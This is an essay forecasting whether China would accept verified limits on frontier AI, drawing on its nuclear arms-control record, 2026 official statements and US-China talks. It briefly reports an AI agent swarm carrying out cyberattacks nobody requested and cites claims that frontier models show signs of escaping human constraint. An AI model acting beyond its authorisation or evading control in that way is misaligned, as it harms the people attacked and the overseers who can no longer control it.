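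Negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty began in January 1994. China had already said it wanted a treaty by 1996, but it carried out six tests between June 1994 and July 1996, about twice its usual pace. It also slowed the talks by demanding an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions. In early June 1996 it announced that it would test only once more, then dropped its demand for the exemption and compromised on inspections. It declared a moratorium after its last test, on 29 July, and signed the treaty on 24 September. Gill and Medeiros call it the first multilateral treaty in which China agreed to a verifiable cap on its own weapons.

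China may have signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) because it had finished the tests it needed. The Japan Times opinion piece *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999) assumed that China signed because it expected a technical breakthrough that would let it stop testing. China later announced that it had mastered miniaturised warheads in the 1970s and 1980s, and a committee of the US Congress accused it of stealing American designs. A Stanford report, *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, links the decision to sign partly to the fact that China had already built an effective force for self-defence.

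Gallagher cites specialists from China's nuclear weapons laboratory and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) who thought the test ban hurt China more than the other nuclear powers. Wu agrees that it locked the Chinese programme at a low technical level. The military wanted more tests, but the foreign ministry argued that refusing to sign would damage China's standing as a responsible power, and the leadership sided with the ministry.

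They could point to plenty of outside pressure. Japan froze its grant aid to China in August 1995, and people in neighbouring Central Asian countries protested at Chinese embassies. After France finished testing in January 1996, China was the only country still testing.

China completed its most urgent tests before accepting the test ban, but it still gave up improvements that its own experts wanted. The suspicion that China signs only agreements that do not limit its weapons programme is therefore only partly right. Using evidence up to autumn 1995, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston wrongly predicted that China would not commit to a ban in 1996 if that held back the programme. A better reading is that China accepted the ban once it had enough weapons to feel secure and refusing would have isolated it.

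The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and China has promised to ratify it as soon as the United States does. In February 2026, American officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied (Newsmax, *Official*, 2026). That July, China said it had kept its moratorium on nuclear testing for 30 years (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on July 30, 2026*, 2026).

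### Refusing to limit warheads

Washington has tried since Trump's first term to bring China into its nuclear arms talks with Russia. In August 2025, China called this "neither reasonable nor realistic", according to TRT World's *Beijing rejects Trump’s call to include China in denuclearisation talks with Russia*. China had at least 600 warheads and the United States had about 3,700. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) repeats Beijing's call for the countries with the largest arsenals to make drastic cuts, which is almost the same condition China set in 1988.

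Meanwhile, China has been expanding its nuclear stockpile, which was only about 260 warheads in 2015, according to Wu. Cyprus Mail's *Trump dampens hopes of nuclear arms deal with Russia and China* (2026) reports that the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. A thousand would still be little more than a quarter of the American number, so China could keep using the same argument for years.

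In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the Chinese, Russian and American presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), sets no limits on any country's weapons, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that it has no timetable. Xi said at the meeting that all nuclear weapons should be banned and destroyed, as China had proposed in 1963.

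Talks that set no limits on weapons have also proved fragile. In November 2023 American officials met Chinese officials for arms control consultations and asked for more openness about China's nuclear forces. China suspended the consultations in July 2024, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that the consultations had made little progress. China also broke off military contacts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade. The two countries had agreed on a presidential hotline and annual naval and air consultations the year before. An arms sale to Taiwan could also end the AI dialogue, even if both sides found the talks useful.

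One report from October 2026 doesn't fit this record. In Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, an unnamed source said Chinese officials were the first to suggest visits to each other's nuclear sites, such as the American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. If the source is right, a government known for nuclear secrecy offered to let Americans in. But the discussions were informal, and China still refused to talk about limiting its nuclear build-up.

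### Arms control as "struggle"

Chinese military writing offers one explanation for all these refusals. According to McGuire, leading PLA strategists call arms control a "struggle" and think that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Anyone who believed this would refuse a limit on AI while China was behind, and might still distrust one after China caught up.

Wu traces the distrust to Chinese leaders' experience of watching the superpowers finish their own tests and then write rules to restrict everyone else's. Those leaders learned to prioritize building up their forces and keeping them secret over reassuring their rivals. Wu thinks China should now change its approach, but doubts that its strategists will see a shared interest in reducing risks until they believe their weapons could survive an American first strike. Not everyone in the PLA thinks of arms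 control as a struggle. According to a summary by the think tank CSIS, the PLA officer Ge Jun argues for confidence-building measures with Washington, using private channels and roughly equal concessions.

Gallagher argues that China is interested in arms control. In her account, Chinese officials value declarations of intent and rules of behaviour, while Americans want numerical limits and detailed verification. Beijing therefore gives great weight to a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which Washington largely discounts. She also argues that China has cooperated when its leaders thought other nuclear powers were moving towards its ideas, rather than when it matched the United States in some capability.

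The dates support her case against the parity theory. China signed the test ban when it was far behind, and it now refuses talks even though its arsenal is much larger. Her own explanation is harder to test, because Beijing can always say other nuclear powers have not done enough.

This history suggests that China will strongly prefer declared norms to verified limits on AI. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons fits that preference. But the norms China proposes often forbid things it already says it will never do, so proposing one is weak evidence that it would give anything up.

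### Agreements that China found easier

China's record looks better when it includes other dangerous technologies:

| Agreement | Opened | China joined | What China had to give up | International inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Never | Tests above ground and under water | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 1992 | None of its weapons | Not of its weapons |
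| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | 1984 | All biological weapons | No |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1987 | 1991 | Ozone-damaging chemicals, on a slower timetable | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Signed 1993, ratified 1997 | All chemical weapons | Yes |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | Signed 1996, not ratified | All nuclear tests | Once in force |

China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on the first possible day, even though the treaty has intrusive inspections. The treaty bans chemical weapons for everyone, so it did not preserve any country's lead, and China did not depend on these weapons to deter an attack. China also benefited because the treaty obliged Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army had abandoned in China. The biological weapons treaty also bans its weapons for everyone and has no inspectors, yet China took 12 years to join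 it.

The Montreal Protocol treated countries unequally, but in China's favour. Developing countries got ten extra years to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, and China joined after richer countries had agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help them pay for it. An AI agreement with a shared ceiling would have some of the same appeal, whereas a freeze would be more like the 1963 test ban.

China has also made promises to Washington about its exports. In 1997 it agreed not to supply Iran with two nuclear reactors and a uranium processing plant, and in return Washington let the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement take effect. Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that the main motive was better relations with the United States. China's compliance with such promises has been uneven. After agreeing in 1988 to stop exporting Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran, it helped Iran build its own version.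 Still, these export promises are the best precedent for a bilateral promise to keep dangerous AI models away from third parties, because such a promise would leave Chinese laboratories free to keep improving their models.

### Turning the record into a probability

China has accepted one verified limit on its nuclear weapons in the 63 years since the 1963 treaty. That is a rate of about 1.6% a year, or 5% over three years. Including the Chemical Weapons Convention doubles the annual rate and raises the three-year figure to about 9%. A reasonable starting estimate is therefore a 5–10% chance that China accepts a verified limit on frontier AI within three years.

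Counting requests gives a higher estimate of one in four. China accepted the comprehensive test ban but refused the 1963 treaty, the superpowers' arms reduction talks and the recent three-way talks. This estimate is a better guide to how China might respond to a serious offer from Washington, because in most of those 63 years nobody was negotiating a new limit with China. No such offer exists, so the lower range is better for now. Both estimates may be too high for a bilateral deal that China has to seek, since China accepted its verified limits in multilateral treaties and has never agreed to one with the United States alone.

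### How the comparison can mislead

These percentages rest on very few cases. If the Chinese leadership had taken the military's advice in 1996, the count for nuclear weapons would be zero.

Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in that a country can have enough of them. China wanted only enough to retaliate, so it could stop testing while the United States remained far ahead. Nobody has identified a level of AI that would keep a country safe however far its rival advanced, so China may never reach a point where it feels able to sign an AI deal, as it did with the test ban in 1996. A cap on AI training would also be harder to verify than a test ban. Distant instruments can detect most nuclear explosions, but inspectors would have to enter data centres to check a training cap, and on-site inspection was one of the two issues China bargained hardest over in the test ban talks.

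On the other hand, an AI system that escaped control could harm the country that built it. China stopped testing nuclear weapons mainly to protect its reputation and its relations with other countries. Fear of its own AI systems would be a stronger motive, and the nuclear record doesn't show how Beijing would act on it.

Private companies build most frontier AI, whereas the Chinese state built the bomb. Those companies would lose customers under a cap on training, and Finke expects businesses with money at stake to work hard to meet whatever condition would loosen a limit, regardless of its purpose. But commercial losses have not always stopped the Chinese government from accepting limits. In 1997 it promised to stop selling cruise missiles to Iran, although the companies that made them objected and lost significant revenue.

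The largest difference between the nuclear and AI cases is speed. China tested its first bomb 19 years after the United States, but it trails in AI by about seven months. The test ban negotiations alone lasted 31 months, more than four times as long as the current US lead in AI. At that pace, China could catch up or fall much further behind before the two governments agreed on a text. China also lost less by waiting with nuclear weapons, because a few hundred warheads could still deter an attack when the United States had thousands. An AI model loses much of its value once a rival has a far better one, so China's patience in nuclear arms control is a poor guide to how long it would wait to seek an AI deal.

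## Weighing what Chinese officials and party journals say

China's statements about AI are more recent than its nuclear record, but they are hard to interpret. On 14 September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering" about AI. The next day he called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". Both statements were official, but judging whether they show interest in a deal requires knowing who was speaking, what he was responding to and whether Beijing would have said the same thing anyway.

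### Ranking the sources

The Communist Party makes policy in China, and officials and editors take their wording from its leader, Xi Jinping. His speeches therefore carry the most authority. The party's journals come next, especially *Qiushi*, its main journal of theory. After them come ministries, state newspapers and scholars, in that order.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
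|---|---|---|
| Xi's speeches | The line that everyone else has to follow | What he would concede in a negotiation |
| Party journals | Which ideas the party wants its officials to take seriously | Whether the leadership has adopted a new idea |
| Ministries | The government's position on a particular event | Concessions it is considering in private |
| State newspapers | How Beijing wants the public to see an event | What it would accept from Washington |
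| Scholars | Which arguments the party allows, and may be hearing | The government's own view |

The order is only rough. A ministry speaks for the government in a way that a journal does not, but the ministry usually applies a line the party has already set.

Ignoring the ranking leads to mistakes. In September the blogger Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi had called a proposal to slow AI down a "Cold War playbook", but the phrase came from an editorial in the state newspaper *Global Times*. Scholars who appear in official media are also easy to overrate. In January *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, published a conversation about superintelligence between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Its publication shows that the party's editors considered the subject fit for discussion, but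 not that the leadership agrees with Zeng.

High rank does not make a statement sincere, and even a sincere statement may not help a forecast. It is evidence that China wants a deal only if Beijing would be more likely to make it when it wanted one than when it did not. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × (chance of the statement if China wants a deal ÷ chance if it does not)

Suppose the starting estimate that China wants a deal is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If a statement is twice as likely to come from a government that wants a deal as from one that doesn't, it raises the odds to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. If both are equally likely to make the statement, the estimate stays at 5%.

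Chinese officials repeat Xi's phrases for months regardless of what they want from Washington, so the repetitions provide almost no evidence of their aims. The informative part of a later text is the part that doesn't repeat his phrases.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first time attending in person. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains why the speech is unusually good evidence. Xi made his fullest earlier remarks on AI in study sessions of the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, and outsiders saw only summaries of them.

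In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi asks for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati believes this was the first time Xi had spoken of losing control of AI in particular, although he had raised the danger in January when discussing future technologies in general.

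She doubts that he meant quite what Western safety researchers mean. In Chinese policy, "controllable" AI can mean AI under political control, safe from hackers or made in China. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's top theory journal suggested an even broader meaning, in which people keep their judgement and power in a world full of AI. This ambiguity affects any declared norm. Human control is the only idea in both governments' accounts of the Shenzhen meeting, and they could sign the same sentence about it but mean different things.

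Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noticed how prominent the risks were in the speech. Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks on AI or mention it in passing. Lu thinks they treated the safety of the most capable models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. In her view, they began to address it as Chinese models approached the frontier, because a country that wants to lead has to respond to others' concerns. If she is right, a smaller American lead makes China more willing to discuss safety. But the strongest Chinese warning of the year appeared in November, after Chinese models had fallen further behind, so the size of the lead cannot fully explain that willingness.

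Most of the speech was about other subjects. Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase that covers American export controls without naming them. He praised open-source models and compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with "both speed and stability". He mentioned the United States once, as the country where scholars first proposed the idea of AI 70 years earlier. He did not suggest a bilateral agreement or a limit on what anyone could build.

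He wanted "true multilateralism", an important role for the United Nations and a consensus-based global framework "at an early date". He also announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier, had been set up in Shanghai. Over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses, build application centres with six regional organisations, including the African Union, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system.

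These offers cost China some money but do not restrain its laboratories. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology have not been very successful, and she wants to see more members join before she believes in this one.

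China preferred multilateral forums before the arguments of 2026, so Chinese officials were not inventing an excuse when they answered an American proposal in September by pointing to the UN. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had already called AI an "international public good".

### An American proposal to slow down

The proposal came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September. He argued for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face.

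Amodei set out three steps, which did not have to come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

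The third step of Amodei's plan concerns China. He wrote that slowing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation, because it was by far the most advanced autocracy in AI, but he also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to refuse China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

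The two halves of the plan depend on each other. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. He therefore wanted the lead to be "as large as possible". His position has not changed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, summarises the third step as working with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and welcomes the new channel for reporting AI incidents.

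These terms are poor for Beijing. China would have to slow down at some point while losing access to the chips it needs to catch up, and Amodei offered only a lower risk of catastrophe in return. China also couldn't have accepted the offer, because Amodei is a private citizen and Trump rejected a slowdown as well.

### The replies from Beijing

In its 13 September editorial about a Cold War playbook, *Global Times* called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The paper also quoted several researchers in a longer report, which Stan describes. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms industry commentator, objected that Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation but openly wanted to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Another state newspaper, *China Daily*, called the proposal a "self-serving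 bid for profit". These are objections to Amodei's terms and motives, not arguments against both countries slowing AI down equally.

The foreign ministry was more careful. Asked about the essay on 14 September, Guo replied that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. When asked the next day about American experts' warnings of the dangers of AI, he took them seriously. Rediff reports that he called for stronger safeguards, said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and supported the UN as the main forum.

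Guo therefore appeared to change his mind in a day mostly because the question had changed. He accepted that AI could get out of control but rejected holding China back as the answer. Schaefer makes the same distinction in a podcast with Polk, *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, where she says that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. She also says that China's diplomatic statement rejected a coordinated slowdown with the United States, which goes further than Guo's quoted words.

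It also matters what a ministry was responding to. Stan presents a complaint by the commerce ministry about American "technological hegemony" as an answer to Amodei's essay, which would mean that the ministry had treated a company executive's essay as American policy. The Korea Times says the ministry was answering an official American warning about Chinese distillation. If the Korea Times is right, the complaint is part of the trade dispute and is not evidence about pacing.

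The most revealing reply to Amodei may be an essay on AI risk that was not addressed to him. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and head of China's main civilian intelligence agency, published it on 13 September. Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, reports that Chen did not mention human extinction. His main worry was that deepfakes and foreign influence operations could undermine social stability, and his second was cyberattacks. Citing the abilities of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, he wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities quickly and on a large scale. He considered this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure.

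McGuire's case for maximum pressure relies on this kind of fear to make China want a deal. But ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Chen calling for China to move faster in setting up a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, which it can do on its own. A security minister can be expected to recommend stronger security, whatever the diplomats prefer, but his essay suggests that fear of American AI can lead to better defences and tighter control at home instead of negotiations.

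### The November essay in Qiushi

On 16 November *Qiushi* published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, under the name Qing Yuan, with no title or institution attached. In a sentence that drew attention abroad, Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI may develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and major risks to human survival might even appear.

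Qing is more cautious about the graver dangers, presenting signs of escape as a present fact, divergent goals as a possibility, and the threat to survival as something that "might even" (甚至可能) happen. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely, to mean a burst of intelligence rather than the technical idea of AI rapidly improving itself. Even so, Qing introduces the sentence with "more alarming still", after describing deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing then concludes that no country can manage these risks alone.

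Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) relays his assessment but cautions that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view, not a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down. Sheehan's claim about how prominent the idea has become is convincing. Editors of the party's main theory journal would be unlikely to print such a sentence if the leadership considered the danger a Western fantasy, though they could easily print it if there were no plan for a treaty.

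In the second part of the essay, Qing blames the failure of international governance on "individual countries" that have imposed several rounds of unilateral export controls, bypassed the UN in favour of small, club-like groups, and ignored developing countries. As a result, Qing argues, the major powers trust each other less, and cooperation has stalled on controlling military AI, sharing open-source models and assessing risks jointly. This can be read as a refusal to cooperate while the controls last, or as a list of things China would discuss if relations improved. Two of them, military AI and joint risk assessment, overlap with what American officials have said they want.

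Qing also makes a practical complaint that has received less attention. Several flaws in widely used open-source models came to light in 2026, Qing writes, and a single flaw harmed companies in dozens of countries. Governments had different rules about what to report, when and in how much detail, which delayed the response. An incident channel with agreed thresholds would address that problem directly. Qing's complaint is the clearest argument in the Chinese statements of 2026 for any of the less demanding kinds of deal, although it is about all countries and not the United States in particular.

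The remedies in the third part are much milder than the warning. Much of the wording is Xi's from July, including the passages on early warning, human control and overstretching the concept of national security. Qing adds a call for safety red lines but does not say where they lie. Qing also says that countries should be free to choose how they regulate AI and that industry should have room to experiment. Because a broad consensus is out of reach for now, Qing argues, governments should start with less sensitive subjects and build trust through projects in climate warnings, public health, disaster relief and services for ordinary people.

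None of these subjects involves the danger that Qing finds most alarming. Working together on flood warnings might build some trust, but neither government would learn from it whether the other's models were slipping out of control. The slow approach also conflicts with the essay's argument that international talks take years while AI changes daily. A government might start with these subjects if it wanted to look cooperative or expected nothing better from Washington at the moment, but probably not if it were in a hurry to limit frontier AI.

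On 27 November the journal republished the essay's remedies on its website almost word for word, with a link to the full essay, but left out the survival warning and the attack on export controls. The editors may have wanted a gentler tone after the Shenzhen summit, or just a short article about solutions.

### Rules at home as costlier evidence

Domestic regulation is better evidence than official statements of how seriously Beijing takes the risks of AI. Officials give up little by making a statement, but a rule that delays a Chinese company's model or forbids its release sets back China's own industry, even if no foreigner notices.

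On 14 September, the day of Guo's remark about fearmongering, Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework. It updates the official classification of AI risks and recommends technical safeguards and other measures. A document like this takes more than two days to write, so it was not a reply to Amodei, and officials had been working on the dangers before the argument began. But the recommendations place little burden on companies until somebody enforces them.

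Other parts of the system are in place or planned. Global Times listed government guidelines in August that call for monitoring AI technology, early warning and emergency response, and others that require AI agents to be safe and controllable. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). China may not follow through on the promise to legislate, but breaking it would be more embarrassing than dropping a phrase from a speech.

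So far the rules have mostly restricted how companies use AI, rather than what they build. Lu notes that China puts only modest requirements on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Schaefer expects this to change soon, with more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. The clearest sign that Beijing is willing to make a real sacrifice would be stopping a leading laboratory from publishing a powerful model for anyone to download. Schaefer says about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, derive from Chinese ones, so Beijing would lose influence it values.

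New restrictions on access to Chinese models need careful interpretation. Arcesati points out that they could come from fear of misaligned AI or from a wish to keep Chinese technology out of foreign hands.

Stricter AI rules in China would have a mixed effect on the chances of a deal. They would make it easier for the two countries to exchange safety practices, since Chinese officials would have their own tests to compare with American ones. But they would also make China's promises less informative, because Beijing could offer Washington measures it had already decided to take. Beijing may also see less need for a foreign agreement if it trusts its own regulators.

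### What the statements add to the forecast

The evidence for interest in a deal is mainly Xi's remark about losing control, the survival warning in *Qiushi* and the repeated claim that no country can manage AI alone. It points to interest in a dialogue, an incident channel or a declared norm much more strongly than in a verified limit, which no Chinese official or journal mentioned. Even the incident channel is open to doubt. Schaefer thinks China's handling of Covid-19 suggests that after a serious AI accident, it would not share what had happened.

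The attacks on export controls, the defence of each country's right to regulate in its own way and the advice to begin with harmless subjects are evidence against a deal. The complaints about export controls are weak evidence, because Beijing would make them whether it wanted no agreement or one that included chips. The advice to begin with harmless subjects is stronger evidence, because a government eager for limits on frontier AI would have little reason to give it.

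The largest group of statements instead supports global rules made at the UN with help from WAICO. China has good reasons to prefer this. Developing countries have a large majority at the UN, and rules made by consensus could not bind China against its will. Qing counts on developing countries' support, and the essay cites World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina observes that China's claim to belong among the developing countries is getting harder to sustain, but that leaders of countries without frontier laboratories may like what China offers.

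China's preference for multilateral agreements does not rule out a bilateral deal, since China agreed to the dialogue with Washington in September while calling for a larger UN role. The preference is also more than an excuse, because both verified weapons limits that China has accepted were in multilateral treaties. But a UN process that includes every country would be very slow compared with a seven-month lead.

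A rough calculation suggests that this evidence barely changes the chance of a verified limit. Suppose a government interested in a limit would be 1.5 times as likely as an uninterested one to let *Qiushi* print the survival warning. That would raise the starting estimate of 5–10% to about 7–14%. But suppose it would also be only 0.7 times as likely to keep insisting on the UN and on harmless subjects first. The combined ratio is 1.05, which leaves the starting estimate almost unchanged. Both ratios are guesses, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. To raise the estimate from 10% to 50%, China would have to say something that a government wanting a limit would be nine times as likely to say as one that did not. A public offer to accept inspectors might be such a statement.

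People who hope for a treaty often mistake concern about risk for willingness to accept limits. Chen's essay shows how a government can fear AI and respond by strengthening its own defences. Such a government might even want more advanced AI to protect itself from everyone else's.

*Global Times* attacked a specific plan, which was to slow AI down while making the American lead as large as possible. People who expect nothing from China tend to treat its rejection of American terms as a rejection of any terms. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual one. An agreement that let China catch up to a shared ceiling would avoid that objection. Xi, Guo and Qing did not say whether China would accept such a ceiling, and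 no American official had offered one.

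## Checking the statements against conduct in the talks

Chinese officials can warn about AI without responding to any proposal, but in talks with the United States they have to accept or refuse proposals, choose whom to send, and decide what to put in writing. Six official encounters between May 2024 and November 2026 produced talks or commitments on AI. Where the record shows or suggests who made a specific proposal, it was usually the Americans.

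### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start a government dialogue on AI. Its only session under Biden took place in Geneva in May 2024, between American technical experts and Chinese foreign policy officials who wanted the export controls lifted. ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) quotes Seth Center, the former State Department official who led the American team, complaining that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" does not suit a subject as new and fluid as AI. Other Americans who took part say they could not be sure the Chinese participants had authority to negotiate. Several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI, so the Americans also struggled to work out whom to talk to.

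The Geneva talks produced no agreement, and neither side made concessions. Singer writes that Washington rejected the idea of trading chips for safety commitments. China's scripted delegation is only weak evidence that it did not want an AI deal, because a cautious government might send one to any first meeting on an unfamiliar subject. The Americans had also prepared for a detailed technical discussion and the Chinese for a broad one.

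Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi committed to human control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, so the idea probably came from the American side. China gave up the option of letting a machine decide on a launch, but it had shown no sign of wanting that option. Still, the commitment was clear, because it covered one type of decision and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting.

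### From Beijing to New York

The subject returned after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AI was on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and Singer credited the Trump administration with putting it there. Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke publicly about AI talks on 14 May. Five days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would start a dialogue, the South China Morning Post reported. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai welcomed this as a more pragmatic framework for discussing AI. The American specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much promise the new channels held.

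The two governments did not hold the dialogue that summer. American officials had hoped for at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to ChinaTechNews. Their priority was a joint working group of officials with technical knowledge and the authority to negotiate, which would have fixed the main problems of the Geneva talks. After many delays, the two governments instead added AI to a meeting about trade. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan, predicted before the summit that the governments would not agree on the working group and said that progress might need "some accident or crisis".

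It is hard to say who caused the delays. On 8 September, American security agencies accused Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation, and China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate if Washington punished them, but by then most of the summer had passed. A Chinese government that urgently wanted AI talks could have named a delegation in June. The delay is therefore some evidence that China saw no urgency, though it would be stronger evidence if the American government had been united on what it wanted.

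Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng finally discussed AI in New York on 20 September, together with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, and China's chief trade negotiator, Li Chenggang. The clearest evidence in the record of who proposed what is Bessent's statement to reporters, quoted in The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*: "The US has proposed that we have a notification mechanism between the two countries." Bessent said the mechanism was for national security incidents and that the two sides had agreed to set up a dialogue. The next day he said he wanted the two countries to agree on the leading dangers, such as AI agents that nobody can control.

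China published much less. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) was about trade except for its headline and last sentence, and that sentence reported only that the teams had discussed AI. Four days after the meeting, China's commerce ministry confirmed that its senior trade negotiators had held their first AI talks with the United States, according to the Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*.

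Greer said that American export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI, which was a change from Geneva. ChinaTechNews notes that China often asked the United States to ease its chip controls as a condition for AI talks, and quotes an adviser to the Chinese government who thought this might no longer be necessary after a series of impressive Chinese models. China may have dropped the condition. It may also have had no need to repeat it in the AI discussion, because Li and He negotiate with Bessent and Greer about trade and could raise chips under another heading at the same meeting.

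### Two versions of the September agreement

On 24 September, shortly before Xi arrived at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Xi then called for AI to remain "always under human control" at the welcoming ceremony, as the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reported. In the private talks, Xi said the two countries could continue their AI dialogue, discuss risks and benefits, and work together against misuse, according to Xinhua's account in The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).

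Both governments published the result. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the Chinese version as one of its eight points, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* quotes the American version.

| Subject | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
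| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | The two countries "agreed to establish" it | The two countries "agree to establish" it |
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence | AI |

The wording is so similar that officials must have negotiated it, so unlike a Chinese speech or an American press conference, it shows what China was willing to accept. China agreed to talk and to create a channel, but not to a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one, or the working group that the Americans had wanted.

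The only real disagreement was about the name. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", presenting a Chinese courtesy as an agreement. Asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "AI".

Chinese accounts of the US position need the same care. The Hong Kong news service etnet carried a version of the talks in which Trump says AI concerns the future of humanity and the two countries should cooperate more on it. Two days later, he told reporters he would "rather not integrate" with China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

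Before the summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it. Neither version of the agreement covers staffing. By 16 November, more than seven weeks after the announcement, the channel was not yet working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the two governments were still relying mainly on direct contact between senior officials. Either government could have caused the delay.

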